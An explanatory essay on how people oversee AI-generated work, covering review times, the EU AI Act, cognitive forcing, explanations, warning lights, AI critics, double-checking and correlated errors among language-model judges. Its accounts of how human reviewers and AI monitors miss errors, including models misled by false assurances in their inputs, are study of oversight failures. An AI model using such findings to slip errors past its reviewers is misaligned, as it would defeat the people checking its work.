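Review times are more informative, but only when they are very short. At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word letter takes four minutes to read, so somebody who approves it after five seconds hasn't read it, unless they did so earlier. In 2023 ProPublica reported on internal documents from the American health insurer Cigna, whose software flagged claims for doctors to reject. Over two months, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each rejected claim, which is too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the account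 of how its system worked.

A long review is weak evidence that someone checked the work, because a reviewer can leave a document open during lunch or read it carefully without opening any of its sources. Some quick approvals are also sensible, such as letting an agent list the files in a folder.

People may respond to constant approval requests by turning them off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped approving each step and instead watched the work, stepping in when something looked wrong. That could be a better use of their attention or a sign of complacency. To tell which, we would need to know how many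 harmful actions they stopped and how many they missed.

### Whether the reviewer can say no

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan. The clerk can confirm the refusal with one click, but needs a written justification and a manager's signature to overturn it. The clerk sees the applicant's score but not the documents behind it, and has a target of 30 decisions an hour. A person still makes every decision, but these conditions make it hard to catch and correct the software's mistakes.

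This clerk lacks time, information and power, and better training would not provide them. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, having to type in a correction made people less willing to flag a figure. Needing a manager's signature is a much bigger deterrent. Anyone judging a review stage can try both approving and rejecting an item, count the steps each takes, and ask what happened to the last few people who rejected something and whether their deadlines were extended.

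Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with part of this. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
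- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

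These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

The bank's clerk has a strong argument under the Act, because someone who needs a manager's signature to overturn a refusal hardly has the authority to override it. But the Act sets no minimum rate for detecting errors. An overseer can understand automation bias and still follow wrong advice, as the physicians in Pakistan did after a 20-hour course. A company could probably document its training, stop button and named overseers without learning how many errors those overseers catch.

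### Who takes the blame

Rules that require human oversight can do harm if people can't provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that the evidence suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable. For example, an agency can answer a complaint about its software by pointing out that an official makes the final decision.

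Green proposes moving the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Green's argument is strongest where no one has tested the reviewers and weaker where measurements show that they catch enough of the errors that matter, although the algorithm could still be unacceptable for other reasons.

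The reviewer may also take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. The nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Early accounts blamed the operators heavily, although the designers had given them a misleading light.

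That doesn't excuse every reviewer. Blame is fair to the extent that the reviewer had the time, information and power to act differently. It was fair to hold the law firms in the State Farm case responsible, because their lawyers could easily have checked the citations and were free to remove the false ones. The bank's clerk, who has two minutes per decision and no documents, is in a position much closer to that of the operators at Three Mile Island.

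Keeping a person involved has value even if they catch few errors. Someone refused a loan or accused of a crime can reasonably want another person to explain the decision, listen to their side and correct any mistake. EU data protection law gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the result in many cases where a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. Responding to these requests requires less vigilance than checking every output in advance.

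Appeals also help the reviewer because the person affected often knows facts that the software lacked, and because errors are more common among appealed decisions. Suppose five of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and four of the five people wrongly treated appeal, along with 36 people whose decisions were correct. The reviewer then sees 40 cases, of which one in ten is wrong, compared with one in 200 among all the decisions. The reviewer can spend an hour on each of the 40, which would be impossible for all 1,000.

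But appeals put the work on people the error has already harmed, and some will lack the time or confidence to complain. Others won't know anything went wrong. A patient whose scan the software wrongly marked as clear has no reason to appeal until symptoms appear.

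## Warnings, explanations and AI critics that support the reviewer

An organisation that can't give its reviewers more time can still change what they see. It can hide the AI's answer until reviewers have formed their own, show them the AI's reasons, mark the parts that look doubtful, or have an AI system list possible errors. These aids have had mixed results in experiments. Much depends on how an aid affects reviewers when the AI is right, because one that only makes them more suspicious will lead them to reject good work along with bad.

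### Deciding before seeing the answer

People who see a machine's answer first tend to start from it when forming their own, which psychologists call *anchoring*. To prevent this, a hospital can have radiologists record a diagnosis before they see the software's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this as one of three *cognitive forcing* designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept an answer. They had 199 online workers look at photographs of meals, pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary versions, the suggestion appeared at once. In the three forcing versions, workers had to choose before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

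When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% of the time for people using the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% with the forcing designs. People who had no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered slightly less than half of the lost accuracy. The three designs worked about equally well, so the results support making people stop and think in general, rather than making them decide first in particular.

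Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% on those meals, though this drop could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing could do more harm than good with a better AI. With an AI that is wrong once in 20 suggestions, people would gain about one percentage point from catching errors and lose nearly five from rejecting good advice.

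The workers rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences weren't statistically significant. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. As with reading aloud, reviewers' opinions of an aid are poor evidence of whether it works.

Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients might become violent. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

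Reviewers who decide on an answer before seeing the AI's have to do all or much of the task themselves. A physician can do that with a diagnosis, but someone reviewing a 40-page report can't write their own first. They can still work out the few most important results, such as the total of a spreadsheet, before they open the draft.

### Making reviewers give reasons

An easier way to make people think is to ask them why they are accepting or rejecting a suggestion. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had university students write a short proposal for a data analysis and then gave them eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were deliberately bad. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fake references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew a conclusion that didn't follow, and one proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

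The main comparison involved 129 students. Those who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the bad ones, while those who also had to write a reason accepted 41%. Both groups accepted most of the good suggestions (81% and 86%).

So the students who gave reasons were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more suspicious. If rejecting a bad suggestion counts as a catch and rejecting a good one as a false alarm, their sensitivity, *d′*, was about 1.3, compared with 0.5 for the other group. In the meal experiment, by contrast, participants did better on wrong suggestions but no better overall.

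But Tao and colleagues also found that students engaged only superficially with giving reasons, and that some lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong. The students made only eight decisions, whereas a reviewer who has to justify hundreds of approvals a week may start pasting in the same sentence each time.

How much a question reduces overreliance also depends on what it asks. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most without increasing mental effort. Asking how the result would change if a key step were different worked less well, although people considered it more helpful. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking neither.

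### When explanations help

Explanations often make people agree with a machine more, including when it is wrong, even though seeing its reasons should help a reviewer notice when they are bad. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of examining its content.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with direct access to the source. People checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three conservation articles, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third an AI-written explanation.

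Both the paragraphs and the explanations made checking faster. People who saw the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people who saw the full article, but those who saw the explanations caught fewer errors, even though some explanations of wrong answers pointed out that the answer was wrong.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer without checking it. An explanation should help when it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem.

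In five experiments, 731 people had to find the correct exit from a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and the route passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The drawing reduced overreliance on the AI in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve but still fairly easy to check, and made no clear difference in the smaller ones. Explanations worked better when they were easier to check, and people relied less on wrong answers when accuracy earned them more money.

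However, every wrong answer in the maze came with a visible mistake, whereas a language model can argue fluently for a false statement without making a mistake the reader can see. An explanation of a legal claim is therefore most useful if it gives the page and exact passage, which the reviewer can look up in a minute, instead of a paragraph on why the claim is plausible, which only adds to their reading.

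The format of AI advice can also affect how people use it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without AI, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI, but the list did not reliably improve accuracy.

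When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its list of five diagnoses chose it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. The list may look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so one or two unusual cases could change these figures a lot.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify errors, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it improved their accuracy. Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with the reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time with little or no explanation. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning, but the reasoning had no significant advantage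 in cases where all three versions of GPT-4's answer were right or all three were wrong.

### A warning light for physicians

Warnings point reviewers to weak cases they would otherwise have to find themselves. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. All the physicians had training in using AI, as in the 2025 trial, and could choose whether to consult the recommendations.

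One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a confidence rating with a traffic light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings made no difference in the three cases with sound recommendations, they raised scores by about 15 points in the cases with faulty ones.

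The rating was the average confidence of three language models, listed in the trial's registration as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also gave the advice, so the rating was not entirely independent. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100% and orange in between.

The overall score averages all six cases, so it can't show what happened when the light was wrong. A red light on a sound recommendation may lead a physician to reject good advice, or only to spend a few minutes confirming it. An orange or green light on a faulty recommendation is more dangerous, because it gives the physician a reason not to check the recommendation. If the three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, they may all assign it high confidence.

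The trial probably tested the light under favourable conditions. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and other models may detect such errors more easily than ones ChatGPT makes on its own. Half the recommendations were wrong, which also favoured the light. If one in 20 were wrong, a 15-point gain on those cases would raise the average by less than one point, and a one-point loss on the rest would cancel it out. The trial also combined the light with information about ChatGPT's accuracy, so it can't show how much either contributed.

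### Highlighted passages and the text around them

Software can also mark doubtful sentences so that the reviewer doesn't have to find them, but the reviewer still has to check them. In an experiment published in 2011 by the psychologists Eslick, Fazio and Marsh, people read stories that contained true and false statements about the world. The researchers printed some phrases in red, so readers only had to judge whether those were correct.

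Contrary to its purpose, the red print made people more likely to repeat the story's false answers in a later test of general knowledge, even when those answers contradicted well-known facts. The experiment measured what people later repeated, not how many errors they caught while reading, but it suggests that highlighting a false statement can make it more memorable without making anyone check it. Highlighting is likely to work better if each marked sentence comes with the source passage that would confirm or refute it.

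People may neglect material that isn't marked. The best evidence comes from the breast-screening readers who missed more of the unflagged cancers when they used AI than when they worked alone. Something similar may happen with text. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which people given excerpts worked faster than people who searched the full document, but missed more of the key information.

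Highlighting therefore has to mark enough of the errors to make up for those people miss elsewhere. Let *s* be the share of errors that the software marks, *m* the reviewer's detection rate for marked errors, *u* the rate for unmarked ones and *h* the rate with no highlighting at all. Highlighting increases the number of errors found if

*s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *u* > *h*, or equivalently *s* > (*h* − *u*) ÷ (*m* − *u*)

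For the breast-screening readers, *h* was 71% and *u* was 39%. With those figures, if reviewers catch 90% of marked errors, the software has to mark at least 63% of all errors to help. If it marks 80%, the reviewer finds about 80% overall, compared with 71% without the software. If it marks only half, the reviewer finds about 65%.

An organisation can measure *u* by planting a few errors in passages the software leaves unmarked. If reviewers miss most of these errors, the organisation can have reviewers read the draft once before the highlighting is turned on.

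### Two experiments on confirmation bias

Checking an answer can make people more confident in it even when it is wrong. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on how this bias affects people who evaluate AI systems that know more than they do. In both, participants learned that the AI was usually but not always right, and gave their own view before seeing its answer.

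In the first, 192 online workers each answered four two-choice questions covering contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The workers could question a language model that had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half of the workers first read the model's arguments for both answers.

The workers' accuracy rose from about 55% before they consulted the model to 71% afterwards, still below the model's own 75%. Those who had read arguments for both sides scored 73%, and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the arguments made people defer less to the model. Talking to it multiplied the odds they gave to its original answer by about five on average without the arguments, and by about three with them.

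People who had read both arguments also did better on the questions the model had got wrong. This result is promising, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison, and each person had only one such question. People who succeeded despite the model's wrong answer had often asked about the same point in different ways and noticed that the model's answers conflicted. That may not work when a model gives the same wrong answer each time.

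People had far more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions from the same fields. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of the freelancers also got a list of questions GPT-4 suggested researching to test its answer.

The list of suggested questions didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it and 75% for GPT-4. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did significantly worse than those without it. In the second wave, which had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer, there was no difference between the groups. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction.

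The freelancers did about 1,700 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question, without improving on GPT-4's answers. Afterward, they were more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong. This fits confirmation bias, but the questions were also hard, and an unbiased search may have turned up misleading evidence. Ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%. That group was too small for a firm comparison, though its two best members scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment.

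Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's answer also has limits. Everyone in both experiments did this, yet they still moved towards the AI's answer when it was wrong. Someone with a weak opinion on Lojban grammar has little reason to stick to it. Neither experiment had a group that skipped this step, so deciding first may still have helped somewhat.

### Checklists

A checklist reminds reviewers of errors they might forget to look for. It works well for errors that recur in a known form, such as a missing *not* in a contract summary. It is less useful for errors nobody has anticipated, and completing it can make reviewers feel that the review is finished.

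Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* that a checklist made an AI model worse at identifying security flaws in code. They gave the model 30 pairs of functions, each with a flawed version and a repaired one. Without help, it classified both versions correctly in 10 pairs. With notes from a code-analysis program, it did so in 11. When the researchers presented the same notes as a checklist, the number fell to five or six, because the model labelled more functions safe once it had worked through the list. The test was small and involved no people, but a tired reviewer might well make the same mistake.

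A checklist may help more if reviewers have to open the document to answer its questions. They can tick "Is the notice period correct?" without opening the contract, but they have to look to answer "On which page does the contract give the notice period, and what is it?" This is an inference from the experiment on written reasons, in which nobody used a checklist.

### AI critics

An AI critic reads the draft and lists possible errors. A Microsoft review (2024) of about 50 papers found that AI self-critiques, in which a model criticises its own output, help reduce overreliance.

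In the same year, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Evaluators preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases where the code contained errors that ChatGPT had made on its own. But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, which is a good reason to have a person check the critic's reports.

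More recent AI critics can find many errors, but that doesn't make them useful if they also reject too much correct work. Litvak's test of AI checking tools didn't count false alarms, and one of the AI auditors that Chen and colleagues tested rejected more than half of the correct restaurant recommendations.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the reviewer does with them. Suppose a report makes 60 claims and one is false. A critic that catches five errors in six and wrongly flags 10% of true claims will raise about six false alarms. If each claim takes three minutes to check, the false alarms take up 18 minutes of the reviewer's time, while checking every claim would take three hours. But if the reviewer changes the text without checking the flagged claims, the changes could introduce six new errors while fixing one.

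A critic that finds nothing wrong may do more harm than one that raises false alarms. Liu and Gao then ran 16,572 audits of C and C++ code with 11 versions of AI models, giving them true and false notes from the analysis program. When a note falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, some models detected up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws. Accuracy never fell significantly when a note falsely stated that a check was missing, because the models looked for the check and found it.

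People seem to make a similar mistake when they overlook cancers and cockpit events that a machine hasn't flagged. An organisation can't solve this just by hiding the critic's "no errors found", since reviewers will take an empty list to mean the same thing. Reviewers can instead write down their own objections before they open the critic's list. These experiments didn't test that combination, and Ghosh and colleagues' results with two kinds of question suggest that two aids aren't always better than one.

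Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the model which notes were wrong, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when it had received false assurances. The gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance. A person can do the same by treating "the dates match the contract" as a claim to check, whether it comes from the draft or the critic.

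### Matching the aid to the error

The table rates the evidence as it applies to document review, so a large experiment on mazes or meals counts for less than it would in its own field. The times required are estimates, except where an experiment set them.

| Aid | Errors it helps with | Cost in time | Strength of the evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Wrong answers that the reviewer could have got right alone | High, since the reviewer does much of the task | Moderate for forcing designs as a group, weak for deciding first alone | People with weak opinions still defer, and may reject good advice |
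| Written reasons | Bad suggestions that a moment's thought would expose | A minute or so per decision | Promising, from one classroom experiment | Reasons become routine, or the reviewer lacks the knowledge |
| Explanations | Errors that are hard to find but easy to confirm | Low if short, high if the reviewer has to follow an argument | Good that the effect depends on the cost of checking | A fluent case for a wrong answer |
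| Source passages | Facts that differ from the source | Lower than searching the full document | Moderate for simple facts, weaker for complex ones | The relevant passage isn't among those shown |
| Warning light | Cases in which other models doubt the advice | A few seconds, plus any extra checking | One trial of 72 physicians with planted errors | False reassurance when the models share the mistake |
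| Highlighting | Errors in the marked passages | Low | Weak for text, with a warning from images | Neglect of unmarked text |
| Arguments for both answers | Wrong answers to questions with clear alternatives | A few minutes per question | Weak, from an unplanned comparison | No overall gain in accuracy |
| Checklist | Known errors that recur | Low to moderate | Weak, and an AI-written list of research questions didn't help | The reviewer ticks the boxes and stops looking |
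| AI critic | Errors that the reviewer would overlook but can confirm | A few minutes per objection | Good that critics find errors, weaker that reviewers end up with better work | Imaginary errors, and trust in an empty list |

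## Using a second reviewer and estimating the errors that remain

Hospitals have two nurses check some medicines, and many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. A second reviewer of AI drafts could likewise catch errors that the first missed. How much this helps depends on how often both reviewers miss the same errors.

### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are *independent*, meaning unrelated, the two together miss 9% of errors (30% of 30%). Real reviewers are seldom independent, because an error that one person overlooks is often easy for the next to overlook too.

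The correlation between their misses, *r*, measures the overlap. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same errors. Let *q* be the share of errors that each reviewer misses. Independent reviewers both miss *q*², while reviewers with identical misses both miss *q*. The gap between those two figures is *q* − *q*², or *q*(1 − *q*), and *r* is the fraction of that gap that the overlap adds:

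joint miss rate = *q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*)

With a correlation of 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21, or 17.4%. The table applies the formula to 1,000 documents, 50 of which contain an error. A single reviewer would miss 15 of those errors.

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 70% | 4.5 |
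| 0.2 | 13.2% | 56% | 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 17.4% | 42% | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 28% | 10.8 |
| 1 | 30.0% | 0% | 15 |

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of sound documents, independently of each other, and one objection is enough to stop a document, together they stop 19% of sound documents.

With a correlation of 0.4 between misses, that pair catches 82.6% of the errors. Under the standard signal detection model, the first reviewer could catch the same share alone by objecting more readily, but would wrongly stop about 19.3% of sound documents. The second reviewer would therefore add almost nothing beyond what a stricter instruction to the first could achieve. The pair does somewhat better if their false alarms overlap as much as their misses, because it then stops only about 15% of sound documents. A second reader may also notice an error that gave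 the first no hint of a problem, and that the first would still miss under a stricter instruction.

### Why reviewers miss the same errors

Two reviewers who have never met can have correlated misses if some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 1% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 59%. Each reviewer then misses 30% of all errors. Both miss about 35% of the hard errors and almost none of the easy ones, so 17.4% of all errors get past both reviewers, the same share as with a correlation of 0.4.

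Shared training can have the same effect. If a law firm teaches its lawyers to confirm that a cited case exists, but not to read it, two of them will both approve a real case that doesn't support the argument. Giving them different jobs should help more than asking both to "review the brief". One could compare quotations with the court decisions while the other recalculates the damages.

A second reviewer who sees that the first approved a document may also be influenced by that verdict, much as people are influenced by a machine's answer. The organisation can prevent this by hiding the first verdict. Some breast screening programmes hide it and others don't, so comparing them is a useful test of this influence.

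### Two readers for each mammogram

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screening mammograms in the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's decisions, and the programme recalled a woman for tests if either asked for it. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82, an increase of 13%. The second reader also recalled 530 women who did not have cancer.

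Doctors diagnosed another 162 cancers before the women's next screening. Six more were found only because the staff who took the X-rays had flagged them. If all 162 were visible on the mammograms, the first reader caught 71% of all the cancers and missed 250, and the second caught only a third of those 250. If both readers missed the same share overall, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses.

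But some of those cancers were probably not visible. If only half were visible, the second reader caught 49% of what the first missed, and the correlation is about 0.4. If none were, there is no sign of correlation. Coolen and colleagues also warn that radiologists might read differently if they knew nobody would read after them.

In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) used records of 1.1 million women in England to compare second readers who could see the first reader's verdict with those who couldn't. Among women attending for the first time, second readers agreed with a recall about 75% of the time if they could see it and 70% if they couldn't. When the first reader had judged the mammogram normal, seeing the verdict made no difference.

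Hiding the first reader's verdict from the second reader had no clear effect on the number of cancers found. The screening centres had not adopted the practice at random, so other differences between them may have affected the results. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch comparison with a larger effect, in which the programme found 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first verdict and 76% when they could. But hiding the verdict also led to more biopsies of harmless growths.

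In England, a third reader or a group settles disagreements between the two readers, a process called *arbitration*. It can remove some false alarms, but only if the readers disagree. If the second reader simply follows the first reader's decision to recall a woman, the woman is sent for tests without that extra check. An earlier English analysis cited by Cooper and colleagues found that double reading with arbitration detected more cancers than single reading would have, with fewer recalls.

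Programmes can also reserve the second reader for the cases that need one most. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI sent each mammogram to either one or two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI also helped radiologists find cancers, so the trial's good results don't isolate the effect of using fewer second readers.

### Double-checking medicines

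Nurses have relied on double-checking for decades with little evidence that it works. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies, of very uneven quality. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, reported 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The researchers who ran it doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

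*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals as they gave medicines in simulations with planted errors. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs who each made a separate check caught 77.7%. If the second nurse's misses had been unrelated to the first's, the pairs would have caught about 89%, so the second nurse provided roughly half the expected gain.

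The gain came from experienced nurses, who caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Double-checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

Part of the explanation is *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort when working with others. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The correlation formula leaves this out because it assumes that each reviewer works as carefully in a pair as alone. If having a partner raises each reviewer's miss rate from 30% to 40%, and the correlation is 0.4, the two together miss 25.6% of errors, only slightly fewer than the 30% that one reviewer would miss alone.

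On a busy ward, two nurses often check together instead of separately. Observers in a Sydney children's hospital watched nurses give 3,563 doses for which hospital policy required an independent double-check. Nurses did this for only 36 of them. For nearly all the others, one nurse told the other something about what to expect, such as the drug's name. Error rates were almost the same with a double-check as without one.

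Two people can discuss an error without noticing it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still have been corrected when the nurses double-checked, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses skip the check. It also notes that a record of two checks doesn't show that they were independent. Likewise, two signatures on an AI-written report don't show that the reviewers worked independently. The second signature is stronger evidence of an independent review if each reviewer records their own findings before they talk.

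### An AI model as the second reviewer

An AI model is a cheap second reviewer and doesn't get bored. But if a similar model wrote the draft, both may make the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with more options, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

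The correlation *r* in the formula concerns how often two reviewers miss the same error, while this agreement rate measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Both matter if the reviewing model works out its own answer and compares it with the draft. If two models are wrong on the same 4% of questions and agree on 60% of those, the reviewing model will approve a wrong answer on 2.4% of all questions. On the other 1.6%, the answers differ, which gives a person a reason to check.

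Better models may not solve this, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Switching to another company's model helped only slightly. After allowing for features such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers two to seven percentage points more often than models from different companies.

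Adding more models also brings less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

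where *k* is the number of judges. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model managed 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in 11.

People often disagree about such sentences too, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models may therefore have looked worse than they would on questions with a clear answer. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result in law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

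At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but knowing which one to believe was difficult. An organisation could have a person check the source whenever any of the models disagreed, although 15 models would also disagree about many answers that the draft had got right.

How often all models fail together depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models tested failed on the same 5.2% of questions in a mathematics test. In a graduate-level science test, each of the 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models. The paper also notes that correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to work out how often three or more will fail together, so an organisation has to measure that directly.

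None of these comparisons measured whether an AI model misses the same errors as a human reviewer. If the two miss different errors, they could make a better pair than two people or two models. An organisation can test this by giving both the same documents with known errors and counting how many of the person's missed errors the model catches.

### Planting errors to estimate what remains

Organisations can estimate how many errors remain after review by planting known errors in the work beforehand. They then count how many of these *seeded errors* the reviewers miss.

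Suppose an editor plants 40 errors in a set of AI drafts, and the reviewer finds 28 of them along with 63 real ones. The reviewer found 70% of the planted errors (28 ÷ 40). If the rate is the same for real errors, the 63 are 70% of the total, so the drafts contained about 90 real errors (63 ÷ 0.7) and about 27 remain.

This estimate is rough because it rests on only 40 planted errors. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 55% to 82%, which puts the number of remaining errors between about 14 and 52.

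The larger risk is that the planted errors are too easy to catch. An editor in a hurry might change a date to the year 2205, whereas the AI system's own mistakes are plausible. If the reviewer catches 70% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones, the 63 real errors found are half the total, and another 63 remain rather than the estimated 27. Planting more errors of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this bias.

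### Comparing two reviewers' lists

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors remain by comparing the errors each of them found, without planting any. The mathematician George Polya described the method in a one-page note, *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976).

Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 20 errors appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 20 of the 24 errors the second found, or 83%. If the 30 errors the first reviewer found were 83% of the total, the work contained 36 errors. Together the two reviewers found 34 (30 + 24 − 20), so two remain.

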